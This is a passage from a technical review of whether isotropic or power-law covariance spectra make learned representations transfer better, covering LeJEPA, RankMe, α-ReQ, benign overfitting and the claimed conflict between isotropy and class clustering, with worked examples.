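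The first lemma compares ridge regression on a stretched cloud and a flat one with the same total variance, for a task whose true weight vector $\beta$ points along the stretched cloud's weakest direction. The bias of the learned weights has length $\kappa\lVert\beta\rVert/(\lambda_d+\kappa)$ for the stretched cloud, which is more than for the flat one because the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_d$ is below the average. The lemma is correct, but it shows only that the stretched cloud gives more bias on some task, and the inequality reverses for a task along the strongest direction.

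The lemma also measures errors in the weights, which don't always carry over to predictions. They do if tasks have equal signal variance, as in the table above. If tasks instead have weight vectors of equal length, a task along a very weak direction has little signal variance, so even a large relative error in its weights adds little prediction error. With eigenvalues 1.999 and 0.001, weights of length 1 and $\kappa=0.1$, the squared prediction bias is 0.0045 along the strong direction and 0.0010 along the weak one. Both are lower than the flat cloud's bias of 0.0083.

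The second lemma concerns a probe without a penalty. The total variance of the probe's weights is $(\sigma^2/n)\sum_i 1/\lambda_i$, which is smallest for a flat spectrum. In the ten-example case, it is 1.05 for the stretched cloud and 0.20 for the flat one. But each direction contributes $\lambda_i\cdot\sigma^2/(n\lambda_i) = \sigma^2/n$ to the prediction error, whatever its eigenvalue, so both clouds have a prediction error of 0.20. Balestriero and LeCun assume that the two data tables have the same column span, which makes the fitted predictions identical. The lemma is therefore relevant to interpreting the weights, but it gives no reason to expect better predictions.

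The theorem covers two nonlinear readouts. One is a nearest-neighbour method that averages the labels of all training points within a radius $r$ of the new point. Its proof rests on these premises:

1. The representations have a smooth density $p$, and new points come from the same density.
2. The radius is small, so that a second-order approximation is accurate.
3. The total variance is fixed, or some other single measure of the size of the covariance matrix.
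4. The label is a smooth function $\eta$ of the representation. Across possible tasks its slope averages zero and has the same mean square $\tau^2$ in every direction and at every point.
5. The curvature of $\eta$ adds the same amount of error whatever the density is.

The readout is biased because more neighbours lie on the side where the cloud is denser, which tilts the average towards the labels there. At a point $q$ the bias is approximately

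$$\frac{r^2}{d+2}\Big(\nabla\eta(q)^\top\nabla\log p(q) + \tfrac12\Delta\eta(q)\Big).$$

Squaring this and averaging over tasks and points leaves a single term that depends on the density. It is proportional to $\tau^2 J(p)$, where $J(p)$ is the average of $\lVert\nabla\log p\rVert^2$, a form of Fisher information. A standard inequality, the Cramér–Rao bound, gives

$$J(p)\ \ge\ \sum_i\frac1{\lambda_i},$$

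with equality only for a Gaussian. For a fixed total variance the sum on the right is smallest when all eigenvalues are equal. The isotropic Gaussian is therefore the unique optimum. For Gaussian clouds with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1 the sum is 10.5, against 2 for the flat one.

Premise 4 is the one that fails when tasks resemble the training data. An encoder that has learned from photographs of animals probably gives high variance to the features that tell animals apart, and a new task about animals will probably depend on those same features. The mean squared slope then differs between directions. If it is $t_i$ along principal direction $i$, the same proof leads to the sum $\sum_i t_i/\lambda_i$, and the best spectrum for a given total variance is

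$$\lambda_i \propto \sqrt{t_i}.$$

If the squared slope is 100 times larger in one direction than in another, the first direction should have ten times the variance. In two dimensions, that spectrum reduces the sum by 40% compared with a flat one. So the theorem yields a flat spectrum because it assumes that tasks have no preferred direction. That assumption may be reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the task. Tasks do sometimes depend on low-variance directions. In the Qwen3 models, for example, probes could read a word's language only from the directions that held the last 2% of the variance.

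Premise 2 is doubtful in high dimensions even if the task is unknown. In an isotropic Gaussian cloud with 768 dimensions and unit variance, the distance between two random points is about 39, give or take 1. A ball small enough for the approximation would contain no training points in any realistic dataset. The theorem also covers only the bias of this readout. The readout's variance depends on how many neighbours fall within the ball, and more of them do when the cloud fills fewer dimensions.

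Balestriero and LeCun also analyse a second readout, kernel regression, which weights training points by their distance from the query point. Instead of the random slopes, they consider the worst case over all label functions with limited slope and curvature. They show that the isotropic Gaussian minimises an upper bound on the bias, which doesn't prove that it minimises the bias itself.

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, object that a flat spectrum is optimal only in the worst case over tasks, and that natural tasks have structure. They also found that LeJEPA doesn't reach its own target, since the participation ratio of its representations stayed far below $d$ throughout training. One reason is that SIGReg is a weak test. When they searched for batches of 256 vectors in 64 dimensions that SIGReg would accept, they found batches confined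 to 48 dimensions that scored better than true Gaussian samples. Of the batches confined to 32 dimensions, 90% still passed. Because LeJEPA's spectrum isn't flat, its good results on image tasks are poor evidence that a flat spectrum helps.

Their second reason is that a vector's length is independent of its direction in an isotropic Gaussian, but LeJEPA's other loss term, which pulls the views of an image together, favours short vectors for ambiguous images, whose views differ most. Das and Chaudhari tested this by replacing SIGReg with separate penalties on lengths and directions. On a 100-class image task, linear probes reached 78.9% with SIGReg, 81.0% with the new penalties alone, and 80.0% when another penalty made length and direction independent.

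The most accurate of these three versions still aims for a nearly flat spectrum, though the title of Das and Chaudhari's paper could suggest otherwise. They prove that if lengths and directions each have the distribution they would have in an isotropic Gaussian, every eigenvalue of the second-moment matrix is within $2/\sqrt d$ of 1, even if length and direction are dependent. With the 256 dimensions they used, that range is 0.875 to 1.125. The experiment is therefore evidence against the Gaussian part of the LeJEPA target, but it provides little evidence about the isotropic part.

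### The case for a spectrum that decays like 1/i

Others argue instead that the best spectrum is a power law, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ close to 1. Ghosh and colleagues support this view with two theorems, one from neuroscience and one from statistics.

The neuroscience theorem limits how flat the spectrum of a smooth representation can be. Suppose a representation has infinitely many dimensions and finite total variance, and the inner product of two inputs' representations changes continuously with the inputs. The eigenvalues must then shrink faster than $1/i$, because otherwise their sum, the total variance, would be infinite. With slower decay, fine detail would carry so much variance that tiny changes in the input could dominate the representation. The flattest spectrum that keeps the representation smooth would have $\alpha$ just above 1.

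A real network has finitely many dimensions, so the sum of its eigenvalues is always finite. In 768 dimensions, the eigenvalues 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to 7.2, and a flat spectrum is also possible. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't constrain $\alpha$ in finite dimensions.

The biological evidence is also limited. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent near 1 in monkeys, as earlier work did in mice. However, it uses only 166 neurons and says that larger recordings are needed. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* warns that such spectra are hard to estimate from noisy recordings with more neurons than trials.

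The statistical theorem comes from *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019), which studies a linear model with more dimensions than training examples. The model fits every label exactly, including the noise, using the shortest weight vector that does so. Overfitting is benign if the model's predictions still approach those of the best linear model as the number of examples $n$ grows.

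Their condition splits the spectrum into $k$ strong directions and a tail. The split comes at the smallest $k$ for which the tail's stable rank is at least a constant times $n$. Up to constant factors, the error caused by label noise is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac kn + \frac n{R_k}\right), \qquad R_k = \frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2},$$

where $R_k$ is the participation ratio of the tail. The model has to put the noise somewhere, and it does little harm if it is spread thinly over a great many weak directions. With 1,000 examples, ten strong directions and 100,000 equal weak ones, the bracket is $0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02$.

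A completely flat spectrum fails for a different reason. With 100,000 equal directions, the shortest weight vector that fits 1,000 examples captures only about 1% of the signal, though the noise does little harm. The condition also requires the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue to be small compared with $n$. Spectra that meet all the requirements have a few strong directions and a long, nearly flat tail.

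The number $\alpha = 1$ appears in one special case. For a fixed spectrum in infinitely many dimensions of the form

$$\lambda_i = i^{-\alpha}\,\ln^{-\beta}(i+1),$$

Bartlett and colleagues prove that when the eigenvalues decay as $i^{-\alpha} \ln^{-\beta}(i+1)$, overfitting is benign exactly when $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta > 1$, a case they describe as unusual. It is not benign for a pure $1/i$ spectrum, which has $\beta = 0$. If the number of dimensions is finite and grows faster than the sample size $n$, overfitting is benign for many slowly decaying spectra, and also for a spectrum that falls exponentially onto a small flat floor.

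Later papers tend to omit these conditions. Ghosh and colleagues include the logarithmic factor in their formal statement and mention that finite dimensions allow a wide range of spectra. But they also write that benign overfitting in infinite dimensions is possible only for power laws. The special case doesn't show this, because it only compares spectra within one family. Arputharaj and colleagues summarise the result as near-optimal generalisation for power-law spectra in infinite dimensions if and only if $\alpha = 1$. This leaves out the logarithmic factor and the requirement that the model fit noisy labels exactly.

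Fitting the labels exactly is the condition that matters most for probes. A probe on 768-dimensional representations can't fit 10,000 noisy labels exactly. It has a unique least-squares solution, so the invariance result applies and $\alpha$ has no effect on its predictions.

Even for models that fit the training labels exactly, the error changes gradually as $\alpha$ moves away from 1. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, studied kernel regression, which is equivalent to linear regression in a space of possibly infinite dimension. With a power-law spectrum and no ridge penalty, the extra error from noise approaches $(\alpha-1)\sigma^2$ as $n$ grows, which is a tenth of the noise variance at $\alpha = 1.1$ and all of it at $\alpha = 2$. With a ridge penalty, the extra error goes to zero and $\alpha = 1$ is no longer special. The best amount of regularisation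 also depends on the task. *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (2023) finds that if the signal also follows a power law and the noise is small, fitting the training labels exactly may be necessary for the best results.

Ghosh and colleagues also ran a simulation with more dimensions than examples, training linear models by gradient descent from zero. Models with $\alpha$ above 1 had high test error and high training error. Since they hadn't fitted the labels, the benign-overfitting theorem doesn't describe them, and their high test error isn't evidence for it. Slow learning in the weak directions is a more likely explanation.

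### Isotropic noise and whitening

None of these arguments lets us judge a representation by its spectrum alone, because the spectrum doesn't show where the signal is or whether there is any. For example, Santoso and colleagues' encoder, which outputs only Gaussian noise, meets the LeJEPA target perfectly and gets the highest possible score on every spectral measure of flatness.

In the ten-example case with two dimensions and $\kappa = 0.1$, a flat cloud that contains the signal gives an error of 0.174. If noise replaces the representations, the error includes the full signal variance of 1. The signal also acts as extra label noise, and the probe fits some of it, which adds 0.33. Always predicting the average label would give a lower error than a probe on this perfectly isotropic representation.

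LeJEPA's training loss rules out this particular encoder, since fresh noise would differ between two views of the same image, but milder versions of the problem can still occur. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) trained small LeJEPA encoders on synthetic images generated from three known factors. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, ridge probes suddenly became worse at recovering the factors and stayed worse, while the training loss kept falling and effective rank, computed from singular values, rose. The encoders had lost one combination of the factors as their spectra grew flatter. It isn't clear how common the problem is, because the study used a simplified recipe and a single image generator, and only three of ten runs declined at the SIGReg weight that Balestriero and LeCun recommend.

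Whitening flattens the spectrum of an existing representation by dividing each principal coordinate by its standard deviation. It therefore amplifies the directions with the least variance most, whether they contain signal or noise. In the 768-dimensional cloud with ten eigenvalues of 10 and 758 of 0.001, if the weak directions are pure noise, noise makes up 0.75% of the total variance before whitening and 98.7% afterwards.

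Whitening doesn't change the predictions of an unpenalised probe. For a ridge probe with 7,680 examples and the best penalty, it raises the error from 0.0014 to 0.091, because the penalty no longer shrinks the noise directions more than the others. A nearest-neighbour readout does even worse, because noise now makes up nearly all of the distance between any two points. If the weak directions had contained the signal instead, whitening would have raised the signal's share of the squared distance from under 1% to almost 100%.

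## Whether spectral scores predict transfer

A team that trains a network without labels often ends up with many versions and no easy way to tell which will be most useful. A score computed from the covariance spectrum needs only unlabelled inputs, so if it predicted accuracy on new tasks, it would make the choice much easier.

Researchers make three different claims about spectral scores such as effective rank. The first is that a low effective rank is a sign of failed training. The second is that, of two models, the one with the higher effective rank will do better. The third and strongest is that raising a model's effective rank improves it. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others. Even if failed runs have low ranks, the run with the highest rank may not be the best, and forcing the rank up may not have prevented the failures.

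### Low rank as a sign of collapse

Most of the evidence comes from self-supervised image models. Methods such as SimCLR, VICReg and DINO train a network to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same image. Giving every image the same vector would achieve this perfectly, so each method also needs a way to keep the vectors apart. When that only partly works, the vectors vary in far fewer directions than the space has dimensions, which is called dimensional collapse.

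Garrido and colleagues use linear algebra to explain why collapse should hurt a linear probe. Put the vectors of $N$ images in the rows of a table $Z$, and their labels in a table $Y$ with one column per class, where each row has a 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere. The probe's scores are $P = ZW + \mathbf 1 b^\top$, so the rank of $P$ is at most the rank of $Z$ plus one. If $P$ has rank $r$, its squared error is at least

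$$\lVert Y-P\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \sum_{i>r}\sigma_i^2(Y),$$

where $\sigma_i(Y)$ are the singular values of the label table. With 100 equally common classes, these are all equal. A probe on vectors of rank 19 therefore has a squared error of at least 80% of what it would get by scoring zero everywhere. The bound disappears once the rank reaches the number of classes.

This argument doesn't quite establish that collapse lowers accuracy. The bound concerns squared error, and a probe can have a large squared error and still rank the right class first. For example, if 100 classes sit at even intervals around a circle, a linear probe can classify every point correctly from two dimensions by giving each class a weight vector that points towards it. The bound also depends on rank rather than effective rank, and a cloud with a very steep spectrum can have full rank despite its low effective rank.

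The experiments support the warning better than the algebra does. Garrido and colleagues tested 110 models trained with SimCLR, VICReg, two VICReg variants or DINO. Every model was a ResNet-50 trained for 100 passes through ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The runs differed in learning rate, weight decay and settings that directly affect collapse, such as the weights of the loss terms. They computed RankMe from the projector's outputs on 25,600 images, and measured accuracy on 11 datasets with linear probes on the main network's output.

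Within each method, accuracy generally rose with RankMe, most clearly for DINO. Nonlinear and nearest-neighbour classifiers gave similar curves. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a high rank is necessary for good accuracy but not sufficient. On StanfordCars, a set of car photographs, the most accurate VICReg model didn't have the highest rank.

Text models can collapse too. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, trained one model to predict the vectors of hidden words from the rest of the sentence, and another to do the same for hidden patches of an image. A gap in a sentence often has several good completions, and a model trained on squared error does best by predicting their average. It can also lower its loss by giving the completions similar vectors. The text model's effective rank degenerated and it transferred poorly, while the image model remained stable. The text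 result recurred with five samples of training data. An earlier symptom than low rank was that an estimate of the information shared by context and target levelled off.

A low score doesn't always mean failure. One of the text models that Santoso and colleagues trained has averaged vectors with an effective rank of only 4.8 in 512 dimensions, yet those vectors match 87% of corrupted texts to the right original among 40,000. "Necessary" is therefore too strong outside the image models for which Garrido and colleagues used it. A rank far below that of comparable runs is still a good reason to check a model.

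### Choosing between runs of one method

Garrido and colleagues also used RankMe to choose training settings, varying one setting at a time and keeping the run with the highest score. The table compares the ImageNet accuracy of that run with that of the run chosen using labels and that of the run whose power-law exponent α is closest to 1.

| Method | Setting varied | Chosen with labels | Chosen by RankMe | Chosen by α |
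|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | Covariance weight | 68.2 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| VICReg | Invariance weight | 68.2 | 67.9 | 67.5 |
| VICReg | Learning rate | 68.6 | 68.2 | 59.5 |
| VICReg | Weight decay | 68.0 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| SimCLR | Temperature | 68.5 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| SimCLR | Learning rate | 68.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |
| SimCLR | Weight decay | 68.3 | 68.3 | 32.3 |
| DINO | Teacher temperature | 72.3 | 72.2 | 71.7 |
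| DINO | Student temperature | 72.4 | 72.4 | 66.2 |

Choosing runs by RankMe instead of with labels lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on average and by at most 1.4. Losses on other datasets were sometimes larger. Among runs with different values of VICReg's covariance weight, the one chosen by RankMe scored 51.1% on StanfordCars, compared with 55.7% for the one chosen with labels.

Accuracy on Food-101, one of the 11 datasets, is exactly 75.0% for every selected run, which looks like an evaluation error. The 32.3% in the table is also suspicious, because the same run is within two points of the run chosen using labels on all ten other datasets.

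RankMe clearly avoids the bad runs, some of which are nine points worse. Its ability to order the good runs is less clear, because most of the remaining differences are below half a point. The results are therefore strong evidence that RankMe detects collapse, but weaker evidence that higher rank is better among models that haven't collapsed.

Choosing the run with the highest score can also require a correction. Garrido and colleagues repeated the test with models trained on photographs of 8,142 species, using a projector with 8,192 outputs. Some VICReg runs then had a RankMe above 2,048, the width of the main network. They capped these scores at 2,048 because the main network can't supply more dimensions than that. With this cap, the chosen VICReg run was almost as accurate as the best one (36.9% against 37.0%). The chosen SimCLR run was 1.5 points behind.

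Garrido and colleagues warn against using RankMe to compare different methods, because collapse isn't the only thing that affects accuracy.

### The power-law exponent

The rival score in the table, α-ReQ, comes from Ghosh and colleagues, who proposed that representations are best when α is close to 1. They measured α at several layers of nine ImageNet-trained networks and trained a linear probe on each layer for STL-10, an object-recognition dataset. The correlation between α and accuracy was −0.92 among layers with α above 1 and 0.49 among those with α below 1, so accuracy tended to rise as α approached 1 from either side. Indoor scenes gave a similar pattern, with correlations of −0.67 and 0.71, although the ResNets didn't fit it.

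Each data point here is a layer, and depth could explain much of the correlation. Ghosh and colleagues note that accuracy increased with depth and that the deepest layers in every network had α near 1. Anything that changes steadily with depth would therefore correlate with accuracy. A better test compares the final outputs of separately trained models.

Garrido and colleagues ran that comparison and could not reproduce the trend. They saw no clear link between α and accuracy on the main network's output. On the projector's output, accuracy tended to be higher when α was lower, with no peak at 1. A power law also fitted collapsed spectra poorly, so α was not a reliable description of the spectrum in those runs.

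Arputharaj and colleagues found that, among models with α below 1, accuracy fell as α rose towards 1, the opposite of the predicted trend. The correlations were −0.54 on CIFAR-100, −0.35 on ImageNet and −0.32 on Places-365. The sign of such correlations can depend on the range of α used for the fit, so these results don't show that a lower α is better. But they leave the claim that α = 1 is special without support outside the original experiments.

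### Comparing models of different kinds

Someone choosing a model from a public collection has to compare different architectures and training methods, and Garrido and colleagues advise against using RankMe for this. Arputharaj and colleagues tested such comparisons on 260 image models, of which 209 were trained with labels, 32 without labels, and 19 using both methods. For each model, they computed the scores on the main network's output and fitted a linear classifier with a small ridge penalty. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the classifier's accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score ranks the models in the same order as accuracy does. Values in parentheses are not statistically significant.

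| Dataset | RankMe | RankMe divided by $d$ | Stable rank | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 0.24 | (−0.14) | 0.23 | −0.60 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 0.22 | (−0.05) | (0.10) | −0.63 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 0.38 | (−0.10) | 0.41 | −0.37 |
| Flowers-102 (flowers) | (0.09) | (−0.20) | 0.41 | −0.76 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | 0.46 | (0.01) | 0.30 | −0.18 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.42 | −0.55 | −0.26 | −0.21 |

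None of the spectral scores reliably predicts accuracy across the whole collection, but RankMe looks far better within a single architecture. Its correlation with accuracy was significantly positive in 23 of the 24 combinations of four architectures and six datasets, and reached 0.94.

Most of that success seems to come from width. In a family of networks, larger models tend to have both higher accuracy and more output dimensions, which allow a higher RankMe even if the spectrum is less flat. After dividing RankMe by $d$, Arputharaj and colleagues found a significant positive correlation in only one of the 24 cases and a significant negative one in eight. These results give little sign that flatness helps. The negative correlations don't show that it hurts, because dividing by $d$ may overcorrect. The normalised score of a steadily decaying spectrum falls as $d$ grows.

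Flatness predicts accuracy among the 32 models trained without labels. Their stable rank correlated with accuracy on all six datasets, at 0.37 to 0.89. A rescaled average of squared cosines, which is low when the length-normalised vectors spread evenly, correlated with accuracy at −0.63 to −0.91 on five of them. Among the models trained with labels, the squared-cosine score had no significant correlation with accuracy on any dataset. Arputharaj and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that self-supervised methods rely on spreading the vectors out to avoid collapse, so the spread shows how well training worked, while training with labels doesn't aim to spread them.

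RankMe was significant on only two of the six datasets for the self-supervised models. Stable rank changes more than RankMe when one direction becomes moderately dominant, so that kind of anisotropy may be what separates good models from bad ones. This is only a guess, because the sample is 32 models from several architectures.

Intrinsic dimension had the most consistent correlations with accuracy, and lower dimension went with higher accuracy. It remained a significant predictor on five of the six datasets after Arputharaj and colleagues controlled for the number of parameters. But among ResNets it was significant on only two datasets, and on satellite images it was significant in only one architecture. Intrinsic dimension and effective rank can also correlate with accuracy in opposite directions. Among ConvNeXt models on CIFAR-100, the correlation with accuracy was 0.82 for RankMe and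 −0.81 for intrinsic dimension.

Santoso and colleagues' two text models had almost equal effective ranks (15.76 and 15.82 in 512 dimensions, both far from isotropic), but their performance differed greatly with the training objective. When the models had to predict text lengths, averaged vectors identified the right original for 6% of corrupted texts in the model trained to match vectors and 94% in the model trained to predict characters. In speech from a synthesiser trained on the frozen vectors, a speech recogniser got 99% of the words wrong for the vector-matching model and 22% for the character-predicting model.

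Effective rank is more informative among the six comparable versions that predict characters. It ranges from 4.8 to 83.6, and versions with a higher rank generally retrieved more texts, although the one with the highest rank came third. Their error rates in reconstructing the text show no such trend with rank. This fits the advice to compare only runs of one method, and it also shows that how well effective rank predicts performance can depend on the task.

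### The claim about time-series forecasting

In *Is isotropy a good proxy for generalization in time series forecasting*, Shelim, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that it is. They ran five transformer forecasting models on 12 real and 10 synthetic datasets and found that forecasts were more accurate when the last layer was more isotropic.

Shelim and colleagues compute the average cosine after subtracting each cluster's mean, as Cai and colleagues do, so their score isn't spectral. Rajaee and Pilehvar showed for GPT-2 that this average can be near zero even when clusters are stretched along a line. The spectrum of the models Shelim and colleagues studied is very steep. On a finance dataset, between one and four directions held 80% of the variance in every layer of every model. In Chronos-Bolt, which has 512 dimensions, a single direction held that much. Shelim and colleagues remark that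 the models forecast well despite this, which is evidence against the idea that good transfer needs a flat spectrum.

The cosine score doesn't rank the errors consistently either. For the model Chronos-T5, a cosine of 0.0011 on one seasonal series went with a normalised squared error of 0.079, while a cosine of 0.25 on a linear series went with an error of only 0.000025. Most of the comparisons that support the claim are between two datasets, two input lengths or two noise levels. Adding noise makes a series harder to predict whatever it does to the hidden states, so the cosine and the error can change together without the cosine being a good predictor of the error.

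### Settings that move both rank and loss

Correlations between rank and performance can change from study to study because training settings affect both. Kulkarni and colleagues could observe this directly because they trained 108 language models themselves and controlled the settings. The models have 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embedding tables and were trained on 8 to 128 billion tokens. The main score is the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, computed from singular values and divided by the maximum possible effective rank.

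Over the whole set, models with a higher effective rank tended to have a lower loss, but with a lot of scatter. Models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5 had effective ranks from 40% to 80% of the maximum. The worst models were trained with a very high learning rate that stayed fairly high to the end of training, and they did not have the lowest effective ranks.

Changing one setting at a time explains much of the scatter:

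| Change in training | Effective rank | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Rises | Falls, then rises again |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Rises in the smallest models, can fall in larger ones |
| Learning rate ends at 10% of its peak, not near zero | Rises | Rises |
| More training tokens | Rises | Falls |
| Higher peak learning rate | Changes little | Falls in small models, rises in larger ones |

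Higher rank would go with better models in a study that varied only the number of tokens, but with worse models in one that varied only the final learning rate. Garrido and colleagues varied several settings that control collapse, such as temperatures and loss weights, which is probably why rank and accuracy were so closely correlated in their data. The row on tokens isn't a clean comparison either, because Kulkarni and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed. The models that saw more tokens therefore also had larger batches, which raise the rank by themselves.

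Effective rank did not predict later performance any better. For text unlike the training data, the ordinary loss was a better predictor than effective rank. After fine-tuning on Python code, the best models tended to have a high rank, but many models with an equal or higher rank did much worse. The geometry of the last-layer hidden states did not explain the differences in performance either.

Effective rank did predict how well the smallest models performed after their weights were stored at lower precision, a common way to save memory. Among Kulkarni and colleagues' 4-million-parameter models, the loss after this step rose almost steadily as effective rank fell. Some models trained with weak weight decay had a good loss beforehand despite an extremely low rank, and became much worse afterward. The pattern was less consistent at 75 million parameters.

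### Rising rank and lost information

A developer may also use a spectral score to monitor one training run and decide when to stop. Kakati's LeJEPA runs test this use, because the three factors behind each image are known. Two factors set shape and one sets energy. The two views of an image share all three factors and differ only in random grain. Kakati uses ridge probes to recover the factors from new images and calls their average $R^2$ "readability".

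Nine of the ten default runs lost readability, nearly always for the same combination of the factors. A nonlinear probe didn't recover it, though another readout might.

RankMe would have misled anyone monitoring these runs. Kakati computed it before the drop and at the end of training for 13 declining runs, including four with a wider projector, and it rose in all 13. With the mean subtracted first, it still rose in 11. At the projector's output, where Garrido and colleagues compute it, RankMe stayed near its maximum throughout and did not reflect the decline.

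In every declining run, the checkpoint with the highest RankMe came at or after the start of the drop. Choosing it lowered $R^2$ by a median of 0.21, the same as taking the last checkpoint. Ten other signals did little better on the whole. Kakati tracked all seven scores from Arputharaj and colleagues' comparison. Apart from α, these scores, including intrinsic dimension, also mostly led to late checkpoints. Selecting by the exponent α tended to give early ones, which did little harm in the declining runs but reduced readability in runs that hadn't declined. Standard methods for detecting sudden changes caught at most 9 of 26 declines within ten passes of their start, even when the best combination of method and signal was picked afterwards.

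This is consistent with the success of intrinsic dimension across 260 finished models, because a score can separate well-designed models from poor ones and still fail to show when one model loses something it had learned. The evidence is also narrow, since ten masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of the image, never declined on the same data, and neither did LeJEPA runs in which the two views had only partly matching shapes. But the nine declines show that a rising effective rank doesn't guarantee that a model is improving.

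### Small language models and the question of cause

Some small language models get worse late in training and then level off, which researchers call saturation. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, trace it to the softmax bottleneck. A model's scores for many contexts are the product of a matrix of hidden states and the unembedding matrix, so their rank can't exceed the model's dimension $d$. If the true next-token probabilities require scores of much higher rank, a narrow model can't match them exactly. Godey and colleagues found that models with fewer than 1,000 dimensions tend to develop degenerate representations late in training, and they attribute the loss of performance to this.

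Kulkarni and colleagues tested whether low rank causes saturation, using Pythia-14M, a small model that saturates. Near the end of its training, the loss rises and the effective rank of the unembedding matrix drops sharply. They trained a second model with the same configuration, except that the feed-forward block in each layer works on the result of the attention block, whereas in Pythia the two blocks work in parallel on the same input. The second model showed neither the rise in loss nor the drop in rank.

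That comparison alone can't show whether one symptom caused the other, because both disappeared together. In a further run with small batches and only 8 billion tokens, the new model's effective rank fell far lower, but its loss didn't rise. A low rank is therefore not enough to cause saturation, unless 8 billion tokens were too few for saturation to appear.

Kulkarni and colleagues go further and call low rank neither necessary nor sufficient for saturation. Showing that it isn't necessary would require a model that saturates while its rank stays high, and none of these three runs does. They also point out that rank dropped abruptly in Pythia and gradually in their own model, and a sudden drop might do damage that a gradual one doesn't. The runs show that a narrow model needn't get worse as training continues, but they don't refute the softmax bottleneck as a limit on how well a narrow model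 can do. A more direct test would be to prevent the drop in Pythia-14M and see whether the loss still rises.

Few experiments raise the rank on purpose and then measure the result. Santoso and colleagues' comparison of two character-predicting models comes close. The models differ in the weight of a penalty that pushes the averaged vectors towards an isotropic Gaussian. Making the penalty five times stronger raised the effective rank from 15.8 to 36.1 and retrieval of corrupted texts from 94.5% to 97.6%. Retrieval of misspelled social-media posts rose from 89% to 97%, but retrieval of posts that also had disturbed spacing fell from 84% to 81%. The share of texts reconstructed perfectly hardly changed. The gain may not be due to rank, because the penalty also acts on the mean and the shape of the distribution, and each model comes from a single training run.

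Increasing effective rank, even without losing information, helps a ridge probe on some tasks and hurts it on others. Santoso and colleagues prove that, for spectra with two levels of variance and a fixed penalty, a higher effective rank lowers the error only when the strong directions' share of the signal is below a threshold. Users cannot determine which side of the threshold their task is on from any score computed without labels.

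## Isotropy and class clusters

Many classifiers work best when the representations of each class form a tight cluster far from the others. In *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh argue that representations clustered this way can't be isotropic. Their claim is false in general; if it were true, a flat spectrum would be bad for every classification task. A narrower claim is true, and it has a strong effect when there are far fewer classes than dimensions.

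### The argument for incompatibility

Mickus and colleagues measure clustering with the silhouette score. For each point, let $a$ be the average distance to the other points of its own class and $b$ the average distance to the points of the nearest other class. The point's silhouette is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. It is close to 1 if the class is tight and far from the others, and negative if the point lies nearer to another class than to its own.

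The argument has six steps:

1. A high silhouette requires large distances between classes and small distances within them.
2. The variance along a principal direction is half the average squared difference between two points' coordinates in that direction. Distances between pairs of points therefore determine the variances.
3. IsoScore rises as the angle between the vector of variances and the vector of ones gets smaller.
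4. Making that angle smaller requires increasing the distances between all pairs of points, including pairs from the same class.
5. The silhouette and IsoScore therefore make opposite demands on distances within a class. A cloud can satisfy both only if no two points have the same label.
6. A linear classifier scores a point by its inner product with a class vector, which is larger when the point is closer to that vector. Training should therefore collapse each class to a single point, which also works against isotropy.

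Mickus and colleagues tested the prediction on four tasks. They trained the embeddings directly, together with a linear classifier, for 1,000 updates and tracked both scores. The sentence vectors came from SBERT, a BERT-type sentence encoder.

| Task | Embeddings | Items | Correlation of IsoScore and silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | SBERT | 10,662 | −0.808 |
| Entailment between two sentences | SBERT | 9,842 | −0.878 |
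| Parts of speech | word2vec | 11,462 | −0.947 |
| Broad categories of word meaning | word2vec | 2,275 | −0.978 |

A repeat with three SBERT models on eight standard language tasks gave correlations from −0.84 to −0.94. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the data points were taken at successive points in the same training runs. Any score that falls steadily during training will correlate strongly and negatively with any score that rises steadily.

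### A counterexample

Put three equally large classes at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each corner one unit from the centre. The corners are $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The class means have variance 0.5 along both axes and no covariance. If the points of each class also scatter around their corner with a standard deviation of 0.01 in every direction, the full covariance matrix is

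$$\Sigma = (0.5 + 0.0001)\,I .$$

The IsoScore is exactly 1. The average distance between two points is about 0.018 within a class and 1.73 between classes, so the silhouette is about 0.99. A linear classifier with one weight vector pointing at each corner separates the classes perfectly. Shrinking each class to a single point would raise the silhouette to 1 and leave the IsoScore at 1.

The mistake is in step 4. The cosine of the angle in step 3 is

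$$\cos\theta = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sqrt d\;\lVert\lambda\rVert},$$

and its square is the participation ratio divided by $d$. Mickus and colleagues drop the denominator, as they acknowledge among the paper's limitations. The numerator that remains is just the total variance, which says nothing about shape. It is larger for a cloud with eigenvalues 100 and 1 than for one with eigenvalues 1 and 1, although only the second is isotropic. Isotropy requires equal variances, and a cloud can have equal variances without having large distances inside its classes.

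Step 6 also has a gap, because a linear classifier doesn't need collapsed classes. Points in the same class can spread any distance in directions to which the classifier gives no weight. The paper doesn't prove that the best solution for a linear classifier is also the best clustering, and it lists this among its limitations too.

### The limit set by the number of classes

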